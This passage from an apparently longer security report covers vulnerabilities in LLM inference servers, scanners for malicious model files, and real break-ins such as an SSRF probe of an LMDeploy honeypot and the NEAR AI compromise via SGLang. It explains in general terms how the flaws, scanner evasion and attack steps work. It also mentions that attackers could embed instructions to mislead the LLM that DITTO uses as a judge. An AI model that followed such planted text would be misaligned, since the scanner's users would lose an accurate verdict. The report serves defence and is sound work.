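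vLLM's CVE-2026-22778 needed no debugging port and no serialized object, only a request with media in it. It combined two weaknesses. When vLLM could not decode an image, it returned the image library's error message to the client, and that message included the memory address of a Python object. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses to make memory attacks harder, so this gave away much of what an attacker would otherwise have had to guess. The second weakness was in the library that vLLM used to decode video, which could write past the end of its memory when it met a malformed JPEG 2000 frame. Together they could let a client run code. Only servers with a suitable multimodal model were at risk, and vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

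vLLM now limits the size of the media it downloads and decodes. Those limits protect the server from running out of memory, but a decoder can have a memory error that a small file is enough to trigger.

### Memory corruption in llama.cpp's RPC server

Like the video flaw, several flaws in llama.cpp are memory errors rather than pickle flaws. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which have no equivalent of pickle but don't stop a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. Its optional RPC server lets one machine use another's processors. The client sends commands, such as one to copy an array, and specifies locations and sizes as plain numbers.

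ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a flaw in the copy command. If the destination array had no elements, the server skipped the check that the destination lay within its buffer. A client could then make the server write outside that buffer. Clients also receive the starting addresses of the server's buffers through the RPC protocol because legitimate commands need them, so an attacker would not need a separate leak like the one in vLLM. The write could crash the server or let the attacker execute code.

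A pickle attack uses the format as its designers intended and works the same way on every machine. A memory attack usually has to match the program's build and the layout of its data, so it takes more skill and fails more often. But memory flaws are also harder to fix. Switching to a plain format would not help here, because the messages already consist of plain numbers. Developers have to check every number in every command, including unusual cases, and a single missed check is enough to allow an attack.

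The flaw's history suggests how difficult that is. NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* describes an earlier flaw in the same server, where a zero in a different field also made the server skip its checks. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) says that the fix for it left two other values unchecked, and that GitHub automatically closed the report about them for inactivity. Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) describes a case in which the server kept using memory that the client had told it to release. The developers fixed the first of these flaws in build b8492 and the last in b8585, but new code introduced the copy flaw in build b11450.

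*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the developers fixed the copy flaw on 24 November 2026, two days before its disclosure, and that it was the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks. People who run llama.cpp on a single machine and have never started the RPC server are not affected.

Ordinary requests can trigger memory errors in llama.cpp too. Averlon's *CVE-2026-21869* describes a setting in completion requests that controls how much old text the server discards when its memory for the conversation is full. The server did not check that the number was positive, and a negative one made it write out of bounds. According to Averlon, no fix was available when the record was published.

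### What vLLM's API key leaves open

An API key protects only partly against attacks by outsiders. It has no effect on the ZeroMQ and TCPStore channels, which aren't part of the web interface, and in vLLM it covers only web paths with certain prefixes, such as /v1.

vLLM demands the key for /v1/score and /v1/rerank, for instance, but not for /score and /rerank, which are alternative versions of the same functions. The paths /classify, /pooling and /generative_scoring are open too. Because /invocations is also open, a key would probably not have kept strangers away from the media flaw.

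Any server that generates text also exposes several control functions. Anyone who can connect can pause the server with /pause, cancel other people's requests with /abort_requests, or change the number of workers with /scale_elastic_ep. The most serious is /update_weights, which is meant for reinforcement learning and can alter the model's behaviour. None of these functions lets callers run their own code. The /collective_rpc endpoint comes much closer because it calls arbitrary methods on the engine, but it is available only in development mode, when the operator has set `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1`. The /version path is harmless by itself, but an attacker can use it to work out which published flaws to try.

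vLLM's guide contradicts itself about one path, /inference/v1/generate. It appears in the list of protected paths and again among those that an attacker can use to get around authentication. Operators who enable it should test whether it needs a key.

The API key also does not protect the optional gRPC interface, a second way for programs to send requests, which has no authentication. Plugins that add new paths to the server need their own authentication unless they use a protected prefix, and a badly written or malicious plugin can silently replace one of vLLM's own paths.

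### Defaults and patches

| Software | CVE | What the operator must have enabled | On by default | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | V0 engine on several machines | No, since 0.8.0 | 0.10.0, according to OSV |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-47277 | PyNcclPipe with the V0 engine | No | 0.8.5 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-32444 | Mooncake integration | No | 0.8.5 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | A suitable multimodal model | Depends on the model | 0.14.1 |
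| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Not stated by Oligo | Not stated | HMAC check, May 2025 |
| Modular MAX | CVE-2025-60455 | Not stated by Oligo | Not stated | msgpack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059 | Image and video generation | No | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3060 | Separate encoder over ZeroMQ | No | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-3989 | Nothing, but an engineer must run the replay script | No | 0.5.10 |
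| SGLang | CVE-2026-7301 | Image and video generation, on a reachable address | No | None named as of May 2026 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-7304 | Custom logit processors | No | None named as of May 2026 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-14890 | Expert-parallel backup | No | None as of July 2026 |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-15969 | Not stated by Action1 | Not stated | An update, version not named |
| SGLang | CVE-2026-111391 | The dumper's network port | No | None named; 0.5.22 is the last version listed as affected |
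| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | Standalone server on a routable address | No | 0.5.6 |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | Separate machines for reading and writing | No | 0.16.0 |
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-90919 | Config Server | Not stated | None named as of September 2026 |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-137567 | RPC server | No | Build b12658 |

SGLang's entries are the hardest to act on. Secualive's *SGLangにおける複数の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese notice from late May, names a fixed version for the chat template flaw but only workarounds for CVE-2026-7301 and CVE-2026-7304. CERT/CC had received no statement from SGLang's maintainers about either. The maintainers may well have fixed both in later releases without announcing it. Until someone confirms a fix, operators who need the affected features have to read the code or test it, and those who don't can leave them off.

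The severity scores barely reflect these conditions. Most of these flaws score above 9, although a typical single-machine text server would be safe from nearly all of those whose conditions are known. Orca explains that its 9.8 for the broker describes the danger once the feature is on. Version 4 of CVSS can record that an attack depends on a special condition. The entry for SGLang's dumper does so and has a score of 9.2, while LightLLM's entry records no such condition and has 9.3.

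### Who should protect an internal channel

vLLM's developers leave it to the operator to isolate traffic between machines. PyTorch's developers take the same view of their distributed-computing features, which accept connections from anywhere, send messages unencrypted and leave out authorization for the sake of performance. When somebody reported the TCPStore's behaviour to them privately, they replied that it was intentional. llama.cpp's documentation calls its RPC server "fragile and insecure" and says never to run it on an open network.

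There is a reasonable case for not checking the messages that machines in a GPU cluster send each other. The machines exchange enormous amounts of data, often over a network built for that purpose, and checking every message would slow them down. Many other kinds of server software also assume a private network, and an operator who exposes an internal port to the internet has ignored a clear warning.

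But the performance argument is weaker for the channels in most of these advisories, because they carry requests and coordination messages, which are small compared with the arrays that GPUs exchange. Nvidia added a check to such messages, and Modular, LMDeploy and LMCache changed their format, so they evidently found the effect on performance acceptable.

Researchers also object that carelessness is only part of the reason operators expose these ports. Antiproof points to SGLang's installation guide and to an official Docker configuration that puts the container directly on the host's network. LMCache's Kubernetes example did something similar. People copy such examples because they come from the developers, and a warning on another page is easy to miss. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers.

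A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask whether an operator who followed the instructions would have been safe. PyNcclPipe fails this test because vLLM listened on all addresses even when the operator supplied a private one. SGLang's broker fails it too, because it ignored the operator's setting. Both were defects regardless of what the documentation said about private networks. llama.cpp's RPC server differs because an operator has to start it deliberately and the documentation is blunt about the risk. That doesn't excuse its memory errors, which its developers do fix, but the operator is mostly responsible for the exposure.

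SGLang's `--host` option set the listening address for both the web interface and the scheduler, though outside clients have no need to contact the scheduler. The guide's advice to use 0.0.0.0 makes sense for the web interface, because a server inside a container usually has to listen on that address to be reachable from outside. vLLM's gRPC interface also uses the web interface's address, even though vLLM's guide says that the gRPC interface should stay private. Giving each socket its own setting, with localhost as the default for internal ones, would let operators expose the web interface without exposing everything behind it.

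A private network also gives only limited protection. It keeps out the internet but not the other machines on the network, and Faisal notes that internal networks are often broader than their operators realise. The V0 flaw in vLLM was dangerous because the machines trusted each other. With unsafe deserialization, an attacker who gets into one of them can take over the rest.

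## How common custom code is in model repositories, and what scanners detect

Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 1.74% of the repositories on Hugging Face's hub. Most of this code goes unchecked by the scanners for uploaded models, which mainly check pickle files. In tests from 2025 and 2026, these scanners missed some malicious pickle files and flagged many harmless ones.

### Counting the repositories

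Siddiq and colleagues began with a published list of 15 hubs and kept the five that are open to the public, allow custom code, and let a program list and load all their models through standard functions. These are Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, and the small collections OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub.

The study counted a repository as having custom code if it had the tag `custom_code` or contained a Python file named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`. Python files whose names began with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_` also qualified a repository. The study included everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

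| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

Matching file names finds repositories that contain code, whether or not the model needs it. Many ordinary Python packages have an `__init__.py`, so the count may include repositories that merely store training scripts. It would also include DeepSeek-R1's repository, although Transformers now has its own configuration class for that model. The method can also miss a repository whose `auto_map` entry points to a class elsewhere. Such a repository may contain no Python, and would be counted only if it had the tag.

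Operators of language model servers are probably much more likely to encounter custom code than the 1.74% figure suggests. That figure counts an abandoned experiment the same as a model with millions of downloads, and 64.4% of the custom-code models on Hugging Face are for text generation. Operators also often want to serve new model designs, which are the most likely to need custom code.

The number of new custom-code repositories on Hugging Face rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peak to the releases of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, but Qwen3 came out on 29 April, too late to explain much of it. OpenCSG's peak came in August 2024, soon after it added a feature for copying repositories from other sites. The five hubs together have about 46,000 repositories with custom code, but some are probably copies of one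 another.

### Which of the files can run at load time

The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, many of which have nothing to do with loading a model. Siddiq and colleagues excluded those by using a program called JARVIS to trace function calls, starting from the files that a loader imports first. They kept the 67,009 files (about 52%) that this chain of calls could reach.

This step makes the later results more relevant, since a flaw in a training script can't harm a server that never runs it. The step isn't exact, because Python code can choose what to import at runtime, and a program that only reads the source can't always predict the choice. A malicious publisher would have good reason to hide code this way. Siddiq and colleagues therefore treat their results as a lower bound.

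### What four code-analysis tools found

They then ran four general-purpose tools on the remaining code. These are the results for Hugging Face:

| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit | Risky habits in Python code | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements, 78% of findings |
| Semgrep | Code that matches security rules | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy inside PyTorch code, 42% |
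| CodeQL | Unsafe flows of data through a program | 1,894 (5.16%) | Possible timing attacks on secrets, 98% |
| YARA | Text and byte patterns linked to malware or file types | 2,562 (6.98%) | A 3D engineering file format, 83% |

Few of these findings have anything to do with an attack. Two harmless lines of the kind that fill model code show why Bandit reports so much:

```python
assert hidden_size % num_heads == 0
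pad_token = "blank"
```

The first line stops the program if two of the model's dimensions don't fit together. Bandit reports it because Python skips such checks in optimised mode, so programmers shouldn't rely on them for security. Bandit reports the second line as a possible hard-coded password because the variable's name contains the word "token". Hard-coded passwords make up 10.6% of Bandit's findings on Hugging Face, and many are probably just tokenizer settings. CodeQL's warnings about timing attacks may have a similar cause. Such an attack infers a secret from how long a program takes to compare it with a guess, and model code has few secrets to compare.

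Semgrep's most common rule concerns efficiency more than security. The second most common, with a third of the findings, matches code that uses pickle through PyTorch, and another 11% of findings are calls to `eval`, which runs text as Python. Neither lets a malicious publisher do anything new, because the publisher's Python already runs with the full permissions of the process. Both can be dangerous when the publisher is honest but someone else controls the input, for example if a client's text could reach the `eval` call.

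Bandit found 3,803 places on Hugging Face where the code downloads something else from the hub without an integrity check, such as a fixed commit. This is one of its less common findings, but it is more useful to an operator, who could pin the repository itself and still get different files from one start-up to the next.

Most of YARA's matches are for a file format that engineers use for 3D models, and are probably accidental. The next most common rules match the names of virtual machine programs, because malware sometimes checks whether it is running in an analyst's test environment, but plenty of legitimate software also mentions those names. Siddiq and colleagues call these matches malicious code in their conclusion, but their results section describes them more accurately as indicators rather than confirmed malicious behaviour.

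The conclusion also states that most repositories have weak defensive coding practices, but Bandit flagged only 7.7% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face and 32% of those on OpenCSG. The figures near 80% don't support the claim because they are shares of all findings, not of repositories.

The study therefore gives a good estimate of how many repositories have users run third-party Python, but it doesn't estimate how many are malicious. All four tools could miss a short, cleanly written file that steals credentials, and a harmless model with a hundred `assert` statements would produce a hundred warnings.

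### What the hubs check

Siddiq and colleagues also compared the hubs' safeguards as of October 2025, using documentation and, where it was public, source code.

| Hub | Checks on uploads | Warnings to users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Automatic scans for malware, dangerous pickles and leaked credentials | Banners about `trust_remote_code` and labels on files |
| ModelScope | None documented | A warning about `trust_remote_code` after the download |
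| OpenCSG | None documented | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review every contribution | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | None documented | A prompt before running a repository's code |

Hugging Face scans files whenever a publisher uploads a change. It also gives some organisations a verified badge, which confirms their identity but doesn't mean anyone has audited their models. None of the five hubs provides a full sandbox for custom code while a model loads.

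The table's entry for OpenCSG may be incomplete. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that the hub uses a closed-source scanner called Gentel. But Gentel did not scan the repository when the researchers uploaded malicious test models, so users had no more protection than the table suggests. They found no scanner for models on ModelScope.

### What developers believe about the setting

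Siddiq and colleagues studied how people understand `trust_remote_code` by searching GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forums for mentions of it and of `trust_repo`, PyTorch Hub's equivalent. They read and categorised 612 relevant items, mostly GitHub issues and proposed code changes.

The most worrying misconception was that `trust_remote_code` only lets a program load a model's metadata. Anyone who believes this has no reason to read the repository's code before turning the setting on. Other developers confused the setting with revision pinning and thought that pinning a revision also granted trust, or the reverse. Some assumed that the setting works the same way in every framework.

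Many of the complaints were practical. Developers reported that higher-level functions did not always pass `trust_remote_code` on to the code that loads the model, so a model failed to load even though they had given permission. This failure is harmless, unlike the vLLM flaws, which let code run without permission. Other developers avoided the setting by copying a repository and editing its files by hand, sometimes because a public leaderboard's rules forbade remote code.

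These posts show which misunderstandings exist, but not how common they are, because people who have no trouble with a setting rarely write about it. The selection was also somewhat subjective, and another team might well have kept a different set. Two of the researchers independently judged which items were relevant, and their agreement was 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A more senior colleague settled the differences.

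### Scanners that read model files

Siddiq and colleagues also ran PickleScan, ModelScan, ModelAudit and the antivirus program ClamAV on their repositories. None of the four reported anything in the code that can run at load time. A clean result is very weak evidence that the code is safe to run with `trust_remote_code` enabled, because these tools mainly inspect serialized model files such as pickles and don't analyse a repository's Python.

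Scanners are more useful for pickle files, where they check which functions a file would call. ModelScan flags any file that references a function on its list of dangerous functions. Fickling flags any function outside a short approved list. PickleScan uses both kinds of list.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two papers identified pickle files differently, but a gap this large suggests that publishers of new models have mostly moved to other formats while many older models remain in use.

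### Tests on 336 files

Kellas and colleagues assembled 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle-based models to compare two scanners with two restricted loaders, which block calls to unapproved functions while a file loads. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) later ran more tools, including their own ModelShield, on the same files.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged or refused, of 252 |
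| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 84 | 51 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | Restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 82 | 91 |
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| Fickling | Reads the file | 2 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Runs the file and watches it | 47 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file and watches it | 44 | 0 |
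| DynaHug | Runs the file and watches it | 84 | 252 |

DynaHug flagged every file, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell malicious files from harmless ones. ModelScan and PickleScan raised their 16 false alarms over `getattr`, a Python function that fetches an object's attribute by name. Attackers can use this function, but it also appears in many harmless model files.

ModelShield performed better than its results suggest, because it reports a file only if the file does something harmful while running, and 23 of the 37 "malicious" files it missed did nothing harmful. Sixteen of those 23 only printed text. Researchers often upload such files to show that an attack is possible. Another of the 37 contained no attack, as Qin and colleagues found independently. Flagging these demonstrations is still useful, since the same technique could carry a real attack, but the test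 provides less evidence about real malware than the number 84 implies.

Two studies disagree sharply about how many malicious files Fickling detects. Ali and Case found that it caught two of the 84 malicious files. In a larger benchmark that includes nearly all of the same files, Qin and colleagues found that it missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it could scan. Both studies found that it flags almost every harmless model. The two teams probably ran the tool or interpreted its output differently, so it is risky to choose a scanner based on a single comparison.

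Files that a scanner can't read also make the scanners harder to compare. PickleScan's miss rate in the larger benchmark was 0%, but Qin and colleagues left out files for which it gave no verdict, including seven malicious files that none of PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling could scan. *Beyond F1* (2026), a benchmark of ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling on 170 files, counts such failures separately from scans that found nothing. The distinction also matters to operators, because a script that blocks only files reported as dangerous will let an unreadable file through.

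### Why most alarms on a hub are false

A quarter of the files in the 336-file test are malicious, but almost none on a hub are, so even a scanner that rarely flags harmless files will raise many more false alarms than real ones there. Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models from public hubs. The scanners flagged 565 models between them, and manual inspection confirmed eight of those as malicious, or about one in 70.

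Hugging Face's own labels have a similar problem. Qin and colleagues collected the pickle scan results for 8,859 files from recent, popular repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that all were harmless. Most were image-recognition models that are rebuilt using `getattr`. Popular models are less likely to be malicious, so the "unsafe" label may well be more reliable for obscure uploads. But the "caution" label covers a third of these files, so it gives users little help in deciding what to avoid.

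Ali and Case also tested the scanners on real malicious models. They used ModelShield to examine 145,000 recent uploads on three hubs and confirmed 41 malicious models. ModelAudit detected 93% of these, Fickling 80%, PickleScan 56% and ModelScan 29%. These results are useful for comparing the four scanners, but not for judging ModelShield, which scored 100% because the 41 were the models it had found. In the 10,000-model sample, where other scanners could find malicious models first, ModelShield caught five of the eight.

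### Attacks designed to evade scanners

An attacker can download the open-source scanners and adjust a file until none of them flags it. Lists of dangerous functions can be evaded this way because Python and its libraries contain other functions with the same effect. A scanner also has to find the pickle inside the model file before inspecting it, and it may do so differently from PyTorch or another library. In that case the scanner inspects the wrong data, or none, while the library loads the malicious part.

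*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 ways in which common software loads pickle-based models, and scanners entirely missed attacks through 19 of them. The best scanner also failed to recognise up to 89% of the dangerous functions the paper identified. The researchers reported their findings to the affected vendors.

Scanner developers have since made more progress on detecting substitute functions than on handling the different ways a pickle can be loaded. Ali and Case tested current versions in 2026 against 15 substitute functions, mostly taken from that earlier work. Fickling detected all 15, ModelAudit 14, PickleScan 11 and ModelScan 7. None of the four detected more than five of ten files that packaged the pickle in different ways. New attacks also continue to appear. Pradhan and colleagues ran five tools on 3,000 models altered with their own methods, and 48.5% of the checks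 missed the attack, although the victim would also have had to install or download something besides the model.

Scanners can have security flaws too. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three in PickleScan, each of which could let a malicious model pass as safe. JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) attributes one of them to PickleScan giving priority to a file's extension when deciding how to inspect it. That flaw affected versions up to 0.0.30 and has a CVSS score of 9.3. The score reflects what could happen when somebody trusts the scan result and loads the file, since PickleScan doesn't run the malicious code itself.

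### Judging what a file does

To avoid relying on long lists of forbidden functions, ModelShield and DITTO examine how a file uses the functions it calls. ModelShield loads the model in a separate process, gives it a made-up input and records the process's requests to the operating system. It reports sequences of requests that match an attack, such as reading a private key and then sending data of a similar size to an outside address. This works no matter how the publisher packaged the code and takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

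However, ModelShield detects only what happens during the test. Malicious code in a model may run only on a certain date, after a certain input, or on a system unlike the test machine. Nine of ModelShield's misses in the 336-file test occurred because the files needed Windows or a Python package that wasn't installed. When Ali and Case installed the packages, ModelShield caught five of the nine.

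DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, simulates a pickle file's instructions without running the dangerous operations. It records how the file would use each suspicious function, then uses a language model to assess whether that use looks like an attack. This lets it accept a `getattr` call that rebuilds part of an image model but reject one that leads to a system command. In the larger benchmark, it detected all 92 malicious files, with an average of seven false alarms on 959 harmless ones.

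DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small, older model, it missed 24 of the 92, mostly demonstrations that the model classified as harmless. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. Attackers write some of the text that the language model processes, so they could include instructions meant to mislead it. Qin and colleagues tried this only in a preliminary test, which DITTO passed. Nobody knows yet how DITTO would perform against attackers who had studied it, and its strong results come from a benchmark that its own developers built.

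### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader reads the model file itself, so it doesn't need to predict how another program will read it. PyTorch's `weights_only` mode uses one approved list of functions for every model, while PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list for each library. PickleBall analyses the library's source code to find which functions a genuine model needs, then replaces anything else in the file with an inert placeholder. Loading stops only if the model tries to use a placeholder. The extra checks add about 2% to the loading time.

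Both loaders stopped all 84 malicious files, but `weights_only` refused 37.7% of the harmless models and PickleBall refused 20.2%. These averages are misleading for most operators. All 95 harmless models that `weights_only` refused came from four of the 16 libraries tested. Two of those libraries make image-recognition models, one handles audio and one labels words in text. `weights_only` loaded every model from the other 12 libraries, including 76 from `sentence_transformers`, which turns text into embeddings. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained a model that `weights_only` would refuse.

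A refusal is safer than a missed attack, but Kellas and colleagues found that the developers of some libraries turn `weights_only` off so that their models will load, which leaves the user with no restriction. The perfect score against malicious files doesn't rule out flaws in the loaders themselves. Two such flaws in `weights_only` have already needed patches, and testing against known malicious models is unlikely to reveal new ones.

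### What a clean scan tells an operator

A clean result means one version of a scanner found nothing it recognised in the files it could read. This makes crude attacks less likely, and ModelAudit's 93% on real uploads suggests that many attackers still use familiar techniques. Adding a second scanner of a different type helps more than running two with similar lists. In the 10,000-model sample, scanners that don't run the files had flagged all three that ModelShield missed.

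The label "safe" can also mean that no scanner examined the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes uploading malicious models in the Skops format to Hugging Face, which displayed "Safe" although none of its scanners supported that format. In the recent repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, 1,266 of the 10,125 files that might have contained pickle had no valid scan result, and 685 of those 1,266 did contain pickle.

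A clean pickle scan also doesn't cover the parts of a repository behind many of the flaws in vLLM, SGLang and Transformers, such as its Python files, chat template and config.json fields. In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) built ConfigScan, a tool that uses a language model to check each configuration file together with the code that will process it. They report thousands of suspicious repositories and configuration files, but that count doesn't distinguish malicious files from merely unusual ones.

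Even a correct warning protects only people who see it and act on it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged and searched for their names in open-source code on GitHub. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 projects. In the recurring code patterns they analysed, developers never verified where a model came from or checked it before loading. The study treats all the flagged models as vulnerable, but some are probably harmless because scanners often raise false alarms. The 22.1% therefore shows how often developers use a model despite a public warning, not how often they load malicious code.

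## Exposed servers, malicious repositories and known break-ins

In November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on a server at NEAR AI, a company that hosts language models for its customers. This is the clearest public case of a break-in through a serving framework. Most other real-world evidence is less direct. Internet scans find servers that strangers can reach, and honeypots (decoy servers that researchers leave open to attack) record what some attackers try, but neither shows that an attacker got into a real system.

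### Servers that strangers can reach

Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets by searching the internet for the fixed bytes that such a socket sends in reply to a new connection. This method finds sockets without attacking them, but it doesn't identify the program behind each one, and plenty of software unrelated to AI uses ZeroMQ. Oligo doesn't give an exact total, a breakdown by framework or a count of the sockets that belonged to inference servers.

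An open socket isn't necessarily vulnerable either. A TensorRT-LLM server that checks the HMAC on each message would probably look the same in this scan as one that doesn't. But the scan also misses sockets inside company networks. Oligo's figure is good evidence that operators expose such channels, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many inference servers strangers could take over.

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests on to model providers and doesn't load models itself. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), Wiz found 3,074 exposed gateways, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example admin key. An intruder could use it to get the owner's keys for model providers and, in Wiz's tests, access to a cloud account.

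Nearly a tenth of these operators had apparently copied an official example into a live system unchanged, which supports the researchers who partly blame such examples for unsafe deployments. That percentage doesn't apply to vLLM or SGLang, which have different weaknesses.

### An attack on a decoy LMDeploy server

In April 2026, the security company Sysdig set up a honeypot with a vulnerable version of LMDeploy, shortly after GitHub published an advisory for CVE-2026-33626. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) records the first attack 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared.

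The flaw does not let an outsider run code. It is a case of server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests to addresses that the outsider can't reach directly. LMDeploy fetched any image address that a client supplied, without checking whether the address belonged to the operator's own network. The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes:

1. The attacker first gave LMDeploy the address from which programs on an Amazon cloud machine obtain their access credentials.
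2. The next target was the usual port of Redis, a database that often runs beside a model server.
3. The attacker then pointed LMDeploy at an outside site that logs visits, which would reveal whether the server could connect to the internet.
4. After downloading LMDeploy's list of its own web functions, the attacker called one that disconnects two machines sharing the work on a request.
5. Finally, the attacker tried three more ports on the server itself, including the usual one for the MySQL database.

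On a real server, the first step could have given the attacker the operator's cloud credentials, which may be as useful as code execution. Sysdig takes the fourth step as a sign that the attacker understood how LMDeploy divides its work between machines. The evidence is weak, because the attacker had just downloaded the list of functions and left out the name of the machine to disconnect. The probe is still interesting because LMDeploy's later pickle flaw, CVE-2026-76850, affected the same kind of deployment.

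Sysdig counts the 12.5 hours from 21 April, when the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. LMDeploy's developers had already published it in their own repository on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig uses the later date because the earlier notice is hard to find without watching the project, but an attacker already watching the project had much longer to prepare. Sysdig set up the honeypot only after the second publication, so it could not have recorded an earlier attack.

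The session shows that a fairly obscure project like LMDeploy can attract an attacker within days, but a single session from one address can't show how often attackers target it. Sysdig found no public demonstration of the attack at the time, though the advisory named the affected file, the parameter and the missing check. The company suggests that language models help attackers turn such details into working attacks, which is plausible, but the recorded session doesn't show whether this attacker used one.

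### The US catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which many organisations use to decide what to patch first. Sysdig noted that LMDeploy did not appear in it, and Wiz found no entry for SGLang's chat template flaw.

These absences are weak evidence. Sysdig published its note on the day of the attack, which would have given CISA no time to react. CISA also lists only flaws with a CVE number, and NEAR AI has not given a number for the flaw exploited in its break-in. An operator who patches only catalogued flaws could therefore miss the one serving-framework flaw with a well-documented victim.

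### The NEAR AI break-in

NEAR AI's confidential mode runs models inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep requests private even from the company. SGLang runs inside that area and handles requests in readable form, so an attacker who can run code in SGLang can read them. NEAR AI reported on 9 November that an attacker had run code in SGLang on one inference server and could have observed the requests the server processed on 8 November, including confidential ones.

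The attacker then moved further into the company's infrastructure, though NEAR AI doesn't explain how. From a system that supported Private Chat, which NEAR AI had deprecated before the break-in, the intruder downloaded about 100 users' names and email addresses, along with plan and balance information for some of them. The attacker also reached 18 AI agents on an older deployment outside the protected environment and took data that included their chat history, settings and logs. Two cloud customers' API keys were visible in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

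After detecting the attack, NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrators' credentials, replaced the agents' tokens and took Private Chat offline. It also patched the flaw on every inference server and reported it to the SGLang project.

The confirmed losses are fairly small, but nobody outside the company can tell how many requests the attacker read. Even a full forensic review might not show this, because a program that copies requests from memory may leave no record. According to The Hacker News, NEAR AI contacted the users whose account details or agents it had confirmed the attacker accessed, but it has not said whether it contacted people whose requests passed through the server that day.

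Some of those people may not have known they were using NEAR AI. The Brave browser's assistant, Leo, runs some chats on GLM 5.3 Flash, a model that NEAR AI hosts. NEAR AI has not said whether the affected server handled any of those chats.

### Which flaw the attacker used

NEAR AI attributes the break-in to a vulnerability in SGLang. Andrew Miller, a volunteer auditor of such services, gives a fuller explanation based partly on NEAR AI's public configuration files. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes three weaknesses that the attacker needed together:

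- SGLang has a function for replacing a model's weights while the server runs, and it deserializes the data it receives in a way that can run code.
- SGLang's design assumes an administrator's password in front of that function, but NEAR AI's configuration did not set one.
- NEAR AI's own proxy, which stood between outside clients and SGLang's control functions, had a bug that let a request through.

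If Miller is right, a password or a sound proxy would have stopped this attack even though the flaw in SGLang had not been fixed. NEAR AI's report mentions neither, so readers could conclude that their only defence is to wait for a patch. As of 10 November, NEAR AI had not said whether SGLang had released one. In the meantime, operators can set the password and check whether outside requests reach the control functions.

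The description resembles CVE-2026-15969, the flaw that let clients get past SGLang's SafeUnpickler. CERT/CC attributes the flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden functions and locates it in the function that loads LoRA adapters. But Miller describes a function that updates the model's weights, and neither Miller nor NEAR AI connects the break-in to that CVE. The attacker may have used a related weakness that had no CVE number yet.

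Miller also dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November, while NEAR AI mentions only 8 November when it describes the requests the attacker could have seen. If the attacker was running code on the server before 8 November, they may have been able to see more requests than NEAR AI's report implies.

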